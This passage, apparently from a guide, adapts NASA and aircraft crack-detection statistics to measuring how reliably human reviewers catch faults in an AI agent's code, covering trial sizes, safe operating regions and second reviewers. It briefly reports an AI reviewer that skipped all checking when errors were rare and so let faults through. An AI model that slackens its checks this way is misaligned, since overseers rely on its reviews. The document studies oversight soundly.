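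For people, low sensitivity may be the larger problem. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and false headlines. When people's own judgement differed from the AI system's, they rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4. Explanations from the AI system produced no clear overall change in either d′ or c.

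Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which a person and the AI system judge each case separately and a second person settles disagreements. Accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher with separate judgements, because the second person, who had not seen the AI system's answer, sided with it much more often when it was right than people did in the first arrangement. The second person also sided with it more often when it was wrong, rejecting only 47% of its incorrect answers. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI system was right 77% of the time, so a company mainly concerned with catching AI errors might do worse with separate judgements.

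## How many errors and how many overseers to test

The simplest trial uses errors of a single difficulty and asks only whether the detection rate there is at least 90%. The code-review company could give a reviewer 29 different errors that each take four minutes to confirm. If the reviewer catches all 29, the company can claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The reason is that a reviewer whose true rate is exactly 90% would catch all of them with a probability of only

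0.9^29 = 0.047

A weaker reviewer would do so even less often. With 28 errors the probability would be 0.052, just over the 5% limit.

The table gives the numbers for some other requirements, all with 95% confidence.

| Detection rate to show | Misses allowed | Errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 29 |
| 90% | 1 | 46 |
| 90% | 2 | 61 |
| 95% | 0 | 59 |
| 99% | 0 | 299 |

When the test allows one miss, the calculation adds the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none. For 46 errors, that is 0.9^46 + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9^45 = 0.048.

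NASA uses the 29-out-of-29 test to qualify individual inspectors, according to Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023) in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*. The test is harsh because a reviewer who really catches 95% of four-minute errors passes only 23% of the time, and one who catches 98% passes 56% of the time. We can therefore conclude little about a reviewer who fails it.

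The test is also easy to misuse. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements* warns against re-inspecting the same 29 cracks after a miss and counting the result as a test of 58, because two looks at one crack are not independent. Retesting with new errors is also misleading if the company repeats the test until the reviewer passes. A reviewer whose true catch rate is exactly 90% has a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. The company should therefore choose the number of errors and the number of allowed misses in advance.

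All 29 errors must also be equally hard. In a large inspection study for the Space Shuttle programme in 1973, C. R. Bishop applied the same reasoning to groups of cracks that differed in size. The cracks in one group were 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep. Bishop credited the inspector with reliably finding cracks as small as the smallest in the group, although the larger ones had made the target easier to reach. Suppose the company made the same mistake with a mixture of errors of one, two, four and eight minutes. Its reviewers catch 88% of eight-minute errors, but each would have nearly one chance in four of passing and being credited with catching 90% of them. If all 29 errors took eight minutes, the chance would be 2.5%.

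Even after a fair pass, the company would not know whether the reviewer catches 91% of four-minute errors or 99%, how the rate changes at eight minutes, or how other reviewers would do. Testing five difficulties this way would take 145 errors and still would not measure the difficulties in between.

### How many errors a curve needs

A fitted curve needs fewer errors because results at each difficulty help estimate the rate at the others. The Department of Defense sets minimums of 60 flaws for hit/miss data and 40 for signal-response data, and notes that 120 hit/miss results give a significantly more precise curve and a smaller a90/95. According to AFGROW, which sets the signal-response minimum at 30, the hit/miss minimum of 60 came from judgement, experience and early simulations.

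Annis and Gandossi set out to check the figure of 60. Their simulated trials varied so much from run to run that they couldn't see small effects, and one set of graphs took three weeks to produce. As a shortcut, they then entered both a hit and a miss at each crack size, weighted by their true probabilities. This gives the confidence bound that a typical trial of a given size would produce, without random variation.

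Their true curve was

log-odds of a hit = −6.907 + 34.53a

where a is the crack size, so a90 was 0.264. The curve has the same shape as the code-review company's, 5 − x, so their results can be converted by matching points with equal log-odds. With 60 cracks, a90/95 was 0.3139. The log-odds there are −6.907 + 34.53 × 0.3139 = 3.93. Setting 5 − x = 3.93 gives x = 1.07, and 2^1.07 is 2.1 minutes. The same steps turn their a90 into the company's h90 of 7 minutes.

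| Errors tested | a90/95 | Log-odds | h90/95 | True detection rate at that difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3505 | 5.20 | 0.9 minutes | 99.5% |
| 60 | 0.3139 | 3.93 | 2.1 minutes | 98% |
| 90 | 0.3017 | 3.51 | 2.8 minutes | 97% |
| 120 | 0.2953 | 3.29 | 3.3 minutes | 96% |
| 180 | 0.2883 | 3.05 | 3.9 minutes | 95% |
| 1,001 | 0.2730 | 2.52 | 5.6 minutes | 93% |

The last column shows how much a small trial limits what the company can claim. With 60 errors, it can vouch for a 90% detection rate only at a difficulty where its reviewers actually catch 98%. These figures assume one independent judgement per error. They are also slightly more cautious than the likelihood-ratio bounds in the previous section, because Annis and Gandossi's bound is right 97.5% of the time in very large trials.

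Annis and Gandossi recommend at least 60 targets, and they think 90 is often worthwhile but more than 90 is often not cost-effective, advice that reflects the price of cracked metal. Going from 90 errors to 180 would raise the company's h90/95 from 2.8 minutes to 3.9, which might let it rely on its reviewers for much more of its work. Whether that is worth the money depends on what an extra error costs and on how many of the agent's errors fall between those two difficulties.

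### Where to place the errors

The number of errors matters less if they cover the wrong range of difficulty. Annis and Gandossi also kept the number of cracks at 60 and varied the range of their sizes. The table converts their results to the code-review scale in the same way.

| True detection rates covered by the 60 errors | h90/95 |
|---|---|
| 26% to 74% | 0.4 minutes |
| 15% to 85% | 0.8 minutes |
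| 8% to 92% | 1.6 minutes |
| 3% to 97% | 2.1 minutes |
| 0.6% to 99.4% | 2.1 minutes |
| 0.2% to 99.8% | 1.9 minutes |
| 0.1% to 50% (all too hard) | 0.3 minutes |
| 50% to 99.9% (all too easy) | 2.1 minutes |

They advise covering detection rates from about 3% to 97%, and choosing a range that is too wide over one that is too narrow. The last two rows are even more useful for planning a trial. If every error is so hard that reviewers catch no more than half, the trial can support a claim of 90% detection only for errors that take about 20 seconds to confirm. If every error is so easy that reviewers catch at least half, h90/95 is as good as with perfectly centred errors, although the estimate of h50 is worse. An experimenter who doesn't know where the curve falls should therefore favour easy errors, which are also the ones that reveal a ceiling.

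In the running example, detection rates from 97% to 3% correspond to errors that take between three minutes and almost six hours to confirm. The company's outside programmers stop after two hours, so it can't measure confirmation times longer than that. A range from one minute to two hours, where reviewers catch between 99% and 13% of errors, is practical and favors easier errors, as it should.

The Department of Defense suggests placing extra flaws near a90, since that is the number engineers use. In Annis and Gandossi's calculations, the gain is tiny. Concentrating the 60 errors towards the easy end gives an h90/95 of 2.1 minutes, the same as spreading them evenly, while concentrating them in the middle gives 1.5 minutes and at the hard end 0.4. Extra errors near h90 add little because reviewers catch nine in ten of them, so most results are predictable, and because finding the 90% point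 also requires a good estimate of the slope.

But these calculations assume that the fitted curve has the right shape. If it doesn't, a company with plenty of errors near h90 can see that its reviewers catch fewer of them than the curve predicts. So it still makes sense to put perhaps 20 of the 60 errors between four and 14 minutes and spread the rest evenly.

AFGROW's ideal is for 80% of cracks to fall between a10 and a90, the sizes that are detected 10% and 90% of the time. For the company, that would mean putting 80% of the errors in tasks that take between seven minutes and nearly two and a half hours. Only about six of the 60 errors would then be in tasks shorter than h90 (seven minutes), which is too few to tell whether the catch rate levels off at 95% or has no ceiling.

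Parker and colleagues give two quick checks on placement in their NASA guidebook. About half of the flaws should lie between the smallest one found and the largest one missed, and misses should make up 30% to 50% of the results. In the company's invented trial, reviewers missed 267 of 800, or 33%. Both checks require some idea of the curve before the trial. NASA can usually get that from earlier studies of the same inspection method, but a company testing its code reviewers for the first time has no such studies, so it needs a pilot.

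### Choosing errors as the results come in

Psychophysicists, who study how people perceive stimuli such as faint sounds and dim lights, also don't know in advance where a person's curve falls. They often solve this problem by choosing each stimulus based on the person's answers so far.

The simplest method is a staircase, which makes the stimulus fainter after two correct answers in a row and stronger after any wrong answer. It settles at the level where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%, which is a detection rate of √0.5, or 71%. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, recalculates the most likely threshold after every answer and presents the next stimulus at that level.

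These methods suit stimuli that take a second to present and that a computer can make at any strength, but code review is slower. To settle near a 90% catch rate, a staircase must require seven catches in a row before moving to a harder error, since 0.5^(1/7) is 91%. If each piece of code takes an hour to review, a single step takes about a working day. The company would also have to prepare many errors that it might never use. And because each reviewer would see a different selection, it would be harder to tell whether a reviewer did badly because they were weak or because their errors happened to be harder.

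Adapting in batches keeps most of the benefit. The company runs a pilot, fits a rough curve and chooses the errors for the main trial. If the pilot estimate of h50 is ten minutes instead of the expected 32, the company replaces some of the hour-long errors with one- or two-minute errors.

The company must choose the replacements by their confirmation time, which it measured beforehand, and not by how often pilot reviewers caught them. If it drops every eight-minute error that all the pilot reviewers missed, the remaining eight-minute errors will be easier than average, and the main trial will overstate the detection rate. The company should also decide in advance when to stop adding reviewers. If it keeps adding them until h90/95 passes some target, a lucky run of results will eventually produce a pass.

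### Why 600 judgements are not 600 results

The calculations so far are based on one judgement per error. In practice, errors take a lot of work to prepare, so several reviewers will judge each one. Statisticians call a design crossed when every reviewer judges every error.

Suppose 10 reviewers each judge the same 60 errors, all equally difficult on the company's scale. Like the 800 attempts in the company's earlier trial, these 600 judgements are not independent, because many of them share a reviewer or an error.

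To see how much this matters, divide the variance of a single judgement into shares. Suppose 30% comes from differences between errors, 10% from differences between reviewers, and the remaining 60% from chance and from how well a particular reviewer happens to know a particular kind of fault. The average over all 600 judgements then has a variance, as a fraction of the variance of one judgement, of

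0.3 ÷ 60 + 0.1 ÷ 10 + 0.6 ÷ 600 = 0.005 + 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.016

Differences between errors average out over only 60 errors, however many people judge them, and differences between reviewers average out over only 10 people. The average of n independent judgements has 1/n the variance of a single judgement. Here that fraction is 0.016, and 1 ÷ 0.016 is about 62, so the 600 judgements estimate the average detection rate only as precisely as 62 independent ones would. If that rate is 70%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 for 600 independent judgements.

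The same formula shows what extra people or extra errors would buy.

| Reviewers | Errors | Judgements | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 62 |
| 10 | 120 | 1,200 | 77 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 95 |
| 20 | 120 | 2,400 | 129 |
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 129 |
| 10 | 600 | 6,000 | 94 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 164 |

With 10 reviewers, the equivalent cannot exceed 100 however many errors are tested, because 0.1 ÷ 10 remains. The limit with 60 errors is 200, regardless of the number of reviewers.

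Two well-known inspection studies took opposite approaches. Bishop had five inspectors search for 420 cracks with eddy-current probes. Later analysts used results from the US Air Force's "Have Cracks – Will Travel" trials for 98 inspectors and 52 cracks. With the shares assumed here, Bishop's 2,100 inspections would be worth about 48 independent ones, and the Air Force's 5,096 about 145.

The shares are a guess, and the best plan depends on them. In the weld inspection trial described earlier, the variance between cracks was about 14 times the variance between inspectors. If the company's 40% split between errors and reviewers in that ratio, 10 reviewers and 60 errors would give as much information as about 101 independent judgements. Doubling the reviewers would raise that to 124, while doubling the errors would raise it to 159, so adding errors would help more. Estimating these shares is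 one of the main reasons to run a pilot.

The company can sometimes get more information from the same reviewing time by giving reviewers different errors. If it prepares 120 errors and gives each reviewer a different selection of 60, each error gets five judgements instead of ten. The total is still 600, but they are equivalent to 74 independent judgements instead of 62. Parker and colleagues still expect most trials to be fully crossed, meaning that everyone judges every item, because the analysis is simpler and everyone faces the same test.

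If the 10 reviewers are the company's whole team, and the company makes no claim about future hires, differences between reviewers add no uncertainty to the team's average. The middle term then drops out, and the 600 judgements are equivalent to about 167 independent ones.

The figure of 62 applies to the average detection rate, not to h90. A careless reviewer lowers the whole curve but doesn't make its slope harder to measure, so a crossed trial loses less precision on the slope than on the average detection rate. The analyst should estimate h90/95 using the model with random effects for reviewers and errors.

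Radiology researchers have the most experience with such designs. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, radiologists read the same set of images, usually to compare two ways of taking or viewing them. Early analyses often treated either the readers or the images as fixed, which made the results look more certain than they were. In 1992, Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published a method that accounts for the sampling of both readers and images, and such methods are now standard. Differences between readers can be large. In 1996, Beam, Layde and Sullivan reported that among 108 American radiologists who read the same 79 mammograms, the share of cancers caught differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and the worst.

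### When most overseers must meet the standard

A group of reviewers can have a good average even when some of them fall well short of it. NASA has dealt with this problem since the 1970s, because the designer of a spacecraft part usually doesn't know who will inspect it.

Bishop's study was the first to propose a crack size that nearly all inspectors would find reliably. He calculated an a90/95 for each inspector, then used the average and spread of these sizes to estimate a size large enough for 95% of inspectors. Engineers write this criterion as 90/95/95, meaning a 90% detection rate, with 95% confidence, for 95% of inspectors.

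When Parker and colleagues reanalysed Bishop's data with modern methods, they found that most of his published crack sizes were too small. In radiography, for instance, Bishop concluded that 95% of inspectors would reliably find a crack that went 70% of the way through the metal. The new analysis raises that depth to 83%. Three of his seven radiography inspectors don't meet the 90/95 standard at a depth of 70%. NASA used sizes derived from Bishop's work for nearly 50 years, and Parker and colleagues found no known failure that resulted.

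NASA's newer method requires at least 10 inspectors, chosen to represent everyone who might do the work, and lowers the required share of inspectors from 95% to 90%. Parker and colleagues wrote that the agency had adopted this rule for the next edition of its inspection standard, *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture Critical Metallic Components* (2023).

To apply the method to code review, the company would fit a separate curve for each reviewer and calculate each one's h90/95. Suppose that 10 reviewers have values of x that average 1.1 (2.1 minutes), with a standard deviation of 1.2. For 10 people, the method sets the limit about 1.3 standard deviations on the cautious side of the average. That gives

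x = 1.1 − 1.3 × 1.2 = −0.46

or about 0.7 minutes. The company would be promising that 90% of its reviewers catch nine in ten errors that take 44 seconds to confirm.

That is much more cautious than it needs to be. If the typical reviewer has an h90 of seven minutes and reviewers differ by one step on the scale, 90% of them really have an h90 above 2.9 minutes. The method gives a lower figure because it allows for uncertainty twice. First, each reviewer's h90/95 is a cautious estimate based on only 60 results. Second, random error in those estimates makes reviewers seem to differ more than they do. A single model for all the reviewers, like Koh's percentile curves in the previous section, avoids the second problem but is harder to fit and explain.

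The method is lenient about the share of inspectors, however, because there is about an even chance that fewer than 90% meet the standard. To raise its confidence in that share from 50% to 95%, the company would have to set the limit 2.36 standard deviations from the average instead of 1.3, which would lower the result to about 18 seconds. Both versions also assume a bell curve, and 10 people are too few to test that assumption.

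Testing 10 reviewers reveals little about the weakest ones. A random sample of 10 has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of including nobody from the weakest tenth. The company would need 29 reviewers for a 95% chance of including at least one person from that tenth, by the same arithmetic as the 29-error test.

A small company can avoid the problem by testing everyone. NASA requires this when a part depends on finding cracks smaller than the agency's standard sizes. The company could then give the hardest changes only to reviewers who have shown they can handle them. But it should not use the 29-out-of-29 test to choose them, because if all 20 of its reviewers catch 98% of four-minute errors, only about 11 would pass.

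### Three designs and what they cost

The costs below use invented but plausible numbers. Preparing each error takes seven hours, including planting it, checking the rest of the code, timing five outside programmers and making spares that the company will discard. Each reviewer then spends an hour on the piece of code that contains it, along with three sound functions. A programmer's time costs £60 an hour.

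| Design | Errors | Reviewers | Preparation | Reviewing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 | 5 | 140 hours | 100 hours | £14,400 |
| Usable curve | 60 | 15 | 420 hours | 900 hours | £79,200 |
| Comparison of two oversight systems | 60 | 20 | 420 hours | 1,200 hours | £97,200 |

Reviewing takes up most of the budget in the two larger designs, unlike in aircraft inspection. NASA considers a study with 400 cracked specimens too expensive today, and Parker and colleagues expect an extra inspector to cost little compared with making and measuring the cracks. In the company's 15-person trial, each extra reviewer adds 60 hours and each extra error adds 22.

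In the pilot, five reviewers judge 20 errors spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to two hours. If reviewers and errors vary as much as in the previous section's example (a standard deviation of 1 for each), the pilot would estimate h50 to within a factor of about 2.3 in either direction, which is precise enough to choose errors for the main trial. It would also show whether difficulty predicts detection at all and how long reviews actually take. The 30 attempts at the six easiest errors would probably reveal a ceiling on detection of 85% or lower, but not one of 95%.

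The company should not publish an h90/95 from the pilot or rely on its estimate of how much reviewers differ. Koshti (2022) warns in *Assessing risk due to small sample size in probability of detection analysis* that samples of about 6 to 30 are likely to be biased and to vary less than the population they came from. The pilot had only five reviewers, so the company should plan the main trial as though its reviewers differ more than the pilot suggests.

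To produce a usable curve, the other 15 reviewers judge 60 new errors, which takes each of them about a week and a half. If the pilot's assumptions hold and the true h90 is seven minutes, h90/95 for a typical reviewer and a typical error would be between four and five minutes. Calculated from a single reviewer's results, it would be only about two minutes, as in the 60-error row of the earlier table. The trial meets NASA's minimum of 10 inspectors and the Department of Defense's minimum of 60 flaws, so it could also support a rough estimate of what 90% of reviewers achieve.

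If the company can't afford this, it should cut reviewers before errors, but keep at least 10 reviewers. With 10, the trial would cost £61,200 and h90/95 would be a little under four and a half minutes. Cutting errors to 30 would save more, but would leave only about 10 errors easier than h90 and too few at any one difficulty to check the curve's shape.

Suppose the company wants to know whether a new AI assistant helps its reviewers catch more errors. It could give the assistant to 10 reviewers and compare them with 10 others on the same 60 errors. With an average detection rate near 70% and the variance shares used above, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points either way, because one group may contain better reviewers.

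A much better design has all 20 reviewers work both with and without the assistant. Each judges 30 of the errors with it and the other 30 without it, and the company arranges the halves so that 10 people judge each error each way. A strong reviewer or an easy error then raises both averages equally. The number of judgements is still 1,200, but the margin of error falls to about 4 points. Radiologists read every image both ways, several weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. A programmer is more likely to remember a bug, so splitting the errors is safer.

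The 4-point margin applies only if the assistant helps equally with every error and every reviewer. If its benefit typically varies by 20 points from one error to another and by 10 from one reviewer to another, the margin grows to about 8 points. The company would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of about 11 points, for instance from 70% to 81%. If the assistant raised the log-odds by the same amount at every difficulty, that improvement would move h90 from seven minutes to about ten and a half. A trial of this size would often miss a smaller benefit, even if it were worth having.

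## From the curve to a safe operating region

The code-review company has a detection curve and must now decide which of its agent's changes reviewers may approve. It can do this by marking out a safe operating region, which contains every combination of difficulty h, time allowed t, overseer skill s and tools k for which

L(h, t, s, k) ≥ D

Here L is the lower 95% confidence bound on the detection rate under those conditions, and D is the detection rate the company requires. If the company used the best estimate instead of L, it would overrate its reviewers about half the time.

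Suppose the company has tested junior and senior reviewers with 20 minutes and with an hour per change, all using the same AI assistant. The table shows the hardest faults for which the lower bound still meets the requirement, with difficulty measured in minutes to confirm the fault.

| Reviewer | Time per change | Hardest fault if D is 80% | Hardest fault if D is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 20 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
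| Junior | 1 hour | 6.6 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| Senior | 20 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Senior | 1 hour | 13 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

If the company requires reviewers to catch 80% of faults, a senior reviewer with 20 minutes may approve changes whose faults take nine minutes to confirm, but a junior reviewer may not, even with an hour. Nobody has tested reviewers without the assistant, so working without it is outside the safe operating region until somebody tests it.

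A reviewer who rejected every change would meet any catch-rate requirement, so the company should also set a maximum false-alarm rate. If its reviewers catch at most 92% of faults, even when the faults are easy, a 95% requirement leaves the safe operating region empty.

### How many faults reviewers must catch

The requirement D depends on how much harm the company will accept. Let p be the prevalence and r the largest share of all outputs that may be both wrong and accepted. Reviewers with a detection rate d let through a share p(1 − d), so the company needs p(1 − d) ≤ r, or

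d ≥ 1 − r/p

If r is 1%, reviewers must catch 80% of the faults when 5% of changes are faulty, and 95% when 20% are. If no more than 1% of changes are faulty, the company would meet its limit without review.

The company can calculate r from the cost of a missed fault and the loss it will accept. If a fault that reaches customers costs £5,000 on average, and the company will accept an average loss of £50 per change, r is 1%. If the average cost is £50,000, r falls to 0.1%, and reviewers must catch 98% of faults even when only 5% of changes are faulty. To demonstrate 98% at a single difficulty, a reviewer would have to catch 149 out of 149 faults.

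The formula counts faults as a share of everything the agent produces, but customers see only what reviewers accept. Suppose 20% of changes are faulty, and reviewers catch 95% of the faulty changes but also reject 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, they accept 10 faulty ones and 720 sound ones, so 1.4% of the accepted changes are faulty. To keep that share to 1%, reviewers would have to catch 96.4% of the faulty changes.

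Estimating p is hard because the company sees only the faults that somebody finds. Suppose reviewers confirm faults in 4% of changes. If they catch 80% of faults, the true prevalence is 5%, but if they catch only half, it is 8% and the requirement rises to 87.5%. A company that took 4% as the prevalence would set the requirement at 75%. With this method, worse reviewers would find fewer faults and so face a lower requirement. The company should therefore estimate p by dividing the rate of confirmed faults by the lower bound on the detection rate.

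A change in prevalence can also change how carefully people or machines check. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* knew the prevalence of errors and could choose how many figures to look up. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all nine, and it switched from none to all nine somewhere between a prevalence of 2% and 5%. Looking up all nine caught every planted error, and looking up none caught no errors, so a reviewer like this would let through 20 errors per 1,000 at a prevalence of 2% and no errors at 5%. People probably don't switch so abruptly, but the low-prevalence effect works in the same direction. An agent that makes fewer errors could therefore leave more errors in the accepted work, unless the company keeps its reviewers checking.

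### A thousand changes at 7 minutes and at 32

METR found that AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. If the errors in those tasks are also harder to catch, the required detection rate rises while the actual rate falls. Suppose 5% of the company's routine changes are faulty and each fault takes seven minutes to confirm, while 20% of its complex changes are faulty and each fault takes 32 minutes. The table uses the curve from the company's trial, 5 − x, and a limit of 1%.

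| For every 1,000 changes | Routine (7 minutes) | Complex (32 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 50 | 200 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 50% |
| Faults caught | 45 | 100 |
| Faults approved | 5 | 100 |
| Share wrong and accepted | 0.5% | 10% |
| Required detection rate | 80% | 95% |

The complex changes contain four times as many faults, and reviewers approve 20 times as many faulty changes. A manager who counted only catches would think review worked better on the complex work, because reviewers send back more than twice as many faulty changes there.

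If prevalence stayed at 5%, the curve would meet the 80% requirement for faults of up to 12 minutes. If prevalence instead rises steadily from 5% at seven minutes to 20% at 32, the curve falls below the requirement at just under ten minutes. These limits use the best estimate of the curve, and they fall to roughly nine and eight minutes, respectively, with the lower confidence bound and with reviewers and faults that vary as much as in the earlier examples.

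Because nobody knows a fault's difficulty before finding it, the company has to apply the region to kinds of work. Suppose half of the faults in billing changes take four minutes to confirm, 30% take 16 minutes and 20% take 64. The detection rate for billing changes is then

0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% = 75%

This misses the 80% requirement, even though reviewers catch nearly all of the four-minute faults. More than half of the faults they approve would be 64-minute faults. The company should also assume a larger share of hard faults than its records show, because known faults are mostly easy.

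### Which errors get a second chance

Aircraft engineers can accept a 90% detection rate because a missed crack usually gets another inspection. AFLCMC's *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018), a US Air Force bulletin, quotes the rule that inspectors must return within half the time a crack takes to grow from the smallest detectable size to the critical size. The bulletin requires engineers to use a90/95 as the detectable size in this calculation and gives a90 only for reference.

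In the invented wing-fitting example from the start, an a90/95 of 3 mm sets the inspection interval at 4,000 flights, so a 3 mm crack is inspected twice before it becomes critical. If each inspection misses one such crack in ten, and the misses are unrelated, at most one in a hundred gets past both. If a90/95 were 8 mm, a crack of that size would become critical in 2,000 flights, so inspectors would have to return every 1,000. Engineers can therefore make up for a poor inspection by repeating it more often.

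The bulletin is also a working example of a safe operating region, with crack size in place of difficulty. For a crack at the edge of an aluminium part, engineers must assume a length of 0.25 inches if the inspector guides a pencil-shaped probe by hand, 0.20 with an edge guide, 0.15 with a purpose-built fixture and 0.08 inches with a probe shaped for edges. These values hold only under listed conditions. For example, the inspector must be able to see the area without a mirror, and any thick paint must first be removed or thinned.

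People sometimes get a second chance to catch an AI error, too. A company can release a code change to a few customers first, and a lawyer may reread an AI-drafted contract before anyone signs it. But making a payment, sending an email or deleting a backup takes effect at once. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed agent runs and found that restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also warn that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat a payment it has already made.

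A crack becomes easier to find as it grows, but a wrong comparison sign in code stays the same size while other programmers build on it. Later evidence of the error helps only if somebody acts on it. In 31% of the failed runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

If a later check finds a share m of the faults that reviewers missed, before they do harm, the requirement becomes

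d ≥ 1 − r ÷ (p × (1 − m))

Suppose a two-week release to a few customers exposes half of the faults that reviewers missed. With a prevalence of 20% and a limit of 1%, reviewers need to catch 90% of faults instead of 95%. The company must measure m on faults that reviewers missed. A trial release might expose 80% of all faults but only 30% of the ones reviewers missed, because a fault that is hard to see in the code may also rarely show up in use.

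### Adding a second reviewer

The most common remedy for missed errors is to have a second person check the work, but this helps less when both people miss the same errors. The table shows how much the benefit shrinks, assuming each reviewer alone catches 90% of errors and their other misses are unrelated.

| Share of errors that neither reviewer can find | Two reviewers together catch |
|---|---|
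| 0% | 99% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% |

Overlap between reviewers' misses matters even when the errors aren't invisible. In an earlier example, reviewers caught about 98% of half the eight-minute faults and 55% of the other half, or 77% on average. Two reviewers would together catch 95% if their misses were unrelated, but about 90% if both found the same half hard.

The Department of Defense handbook calls it a misconception that inspecting the same item repeatedly with the same inspection system improves detection. Its argument supports the earlier point that repeated inspections don't count as extra specimens in a trial. But it also concludes that repeated inspections of a part in service reveal nothing more about the part's fitness. That doesn't follow, because a second look may well find a crack that an inspector missed through a moment's inattention.

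Whether another look helps therefore depends on why people miss things. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe tested this in *Errors in visual search* by asking people to find a letter T among Ls and showing them every display twice. When the letters were white on plain grey, a miss on the first showing did not predict a miss on the second, so the misses were almost entirely random. When the letters varied in contrast on a noisy background, people missed some of the same targets both times, especially the faint ones.

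They estimated the share of targets that a person would miss every time from three observed rates. If M1 and M2 are the miss rates on the two showings and M12 is the share of targets missed both times, then

fixed share = (M12 − M1 × M2) ÷ (1 − M1 − M2 + M12)

The company can use the same formula for two reviewers who check the same planted faults separately. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of the faults, and 20% of the faults are missed by both. If their misses were unrelated, that overlap would be 9%. The fixed share is (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ (1 − 0.60 + 0.20), or 18%. Together the two reviewers catch 80%, and under this model a third would raise that only to about 81%. The formula simplifies by treating each fault as either impossible to find or as easy to find as the others, but it is a cheap way to check whether another reviewer is worth paying for.

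Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the fixed misses. A dot that jumped around the display did not help, and neither did a frame that spiralled across it. Drawing a box around every letter did help, but it slowed people down. Finding a letter is far simpler than understanding code, so the result only hints that requiring a reviewer to give a verdict on every function is worth trying before adding a second unguided reading.

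A second person can also change how hard the first one works. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's results to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. As a result, the two together found no more than one person alone. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the team did better than one person.

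As described earlier, Bertović's inspectors, who worked one after the other, did not slacken in this way. But her second experiment shows a limit to checking finished work. She gave 55 people a colleague's inspection report in which she had planted three missed flaws, two false alarms and eight wrong flaw sizes. Their results contained fewer missed flaws and false alarms than the report but, on average, just as many wrong sizes. Bertović also describes an experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checking transcripts made more mistakes when they believed a reliable partner was doing the same job.

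The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's verdict, and both should expect to hear how they did. German nuclear safety rules similarly require the plant's owner and an authorized inspector to do separate manual ultrasonic tests of the most critical components. Bertović's contacts told her that in other industries a supervisor often checks only the report sheet. The equivalent in code review is a second approver who sees the first approval and approves the change without checking the code.

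Reviewers with different strengths should share fewer blind spots, but two AI reviewers may be too alike. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that three AI reviewers of the same scientific paper tended to raise overlapping criticisms, so the second or third often added little. This finding covers only the criticisms they raised, but they may also miss the same problems.

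Combining people with an AI checker looks more promising. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment reviews in SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme, and counted how many jurisdictions would meet a target for errors. When staff reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target if it flagged every detectable error and 17 if it flagged 60% of them. When staff also continued their ordinary reviews, the figures rose to 27 and 25, because people could find errors in cases the AI had not flagged. The simulation assumes its detection rates, so it doesn't show how well real staff would do.

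Even if the reviewers' misses were unrelated, the company would need five reviewers to catch 95% of the faults at 32 minutes, where each reviewer catches half.

### What to do outside the region

The company can try to bring complex changes inside the region by splitting them up. Suppose it splits a change with a 20% chance of a fault into four parts, each with a 5% chance. If the whole may have at most a 1% chance of being wrong and accepted, each part may have at most a 0.25% chance. Reviewers must then catch 1 − 0.25 ÷ 5 = 95% of the faults in each part, the same rate as for the whole change. Splitting therefore helps only if it makes the faults easier to catch. On the company's curve, reviewers catch 95% of four-minute faults, so splitting would have to turn 32-minute faults into four-minute faults, or about three-minute faults to satisfy the lower bound. Faults in how the parts fit together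 may stay as hard to catch as before, and somebody must review those separately.

More time may also help, but the company should rely on it only if its trial tested the longer time. In the table at the start of this section, giving a senior reviewer an hour instead of 20 minutes raises the reviewer's limit from 9.3 minutes to 13, still far below 32.

A tool can raise the detection rate, save time or do both. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not answered a claim. With the assistant, people made 62% fewer errors about the balance of a debt, 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They also took 24% to 34% less time, depending on the requirement, though two of the time savings were not statistically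 significant. The error reductions measure overall accuracy, so a designer can't read them as equal improvements in detection. Precision generally rose, and there was no evidence that recall (the equivalent of the detection rate) fell.

Automatic checks reduce the number of faults that reach reviewers, but they tend to remove the easy ones. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 changes are faulty, and half of the faults take seven minutes to confirm while the other half take 64. Reviewers alone would approve 10 of the easier faults and 73 of the harder ones, or 83 faulty changes. If automatic tests then caught only the seven-minute faults, and all of them, the share of changes with faults would fall from 20% to 10%, but reviewers would still approve 73 faulty changes. Their detection rate among the faults they saw would fall from 58% to 27%. The company therefore has to reassess which faults remain whenever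 it adds an automatic check.

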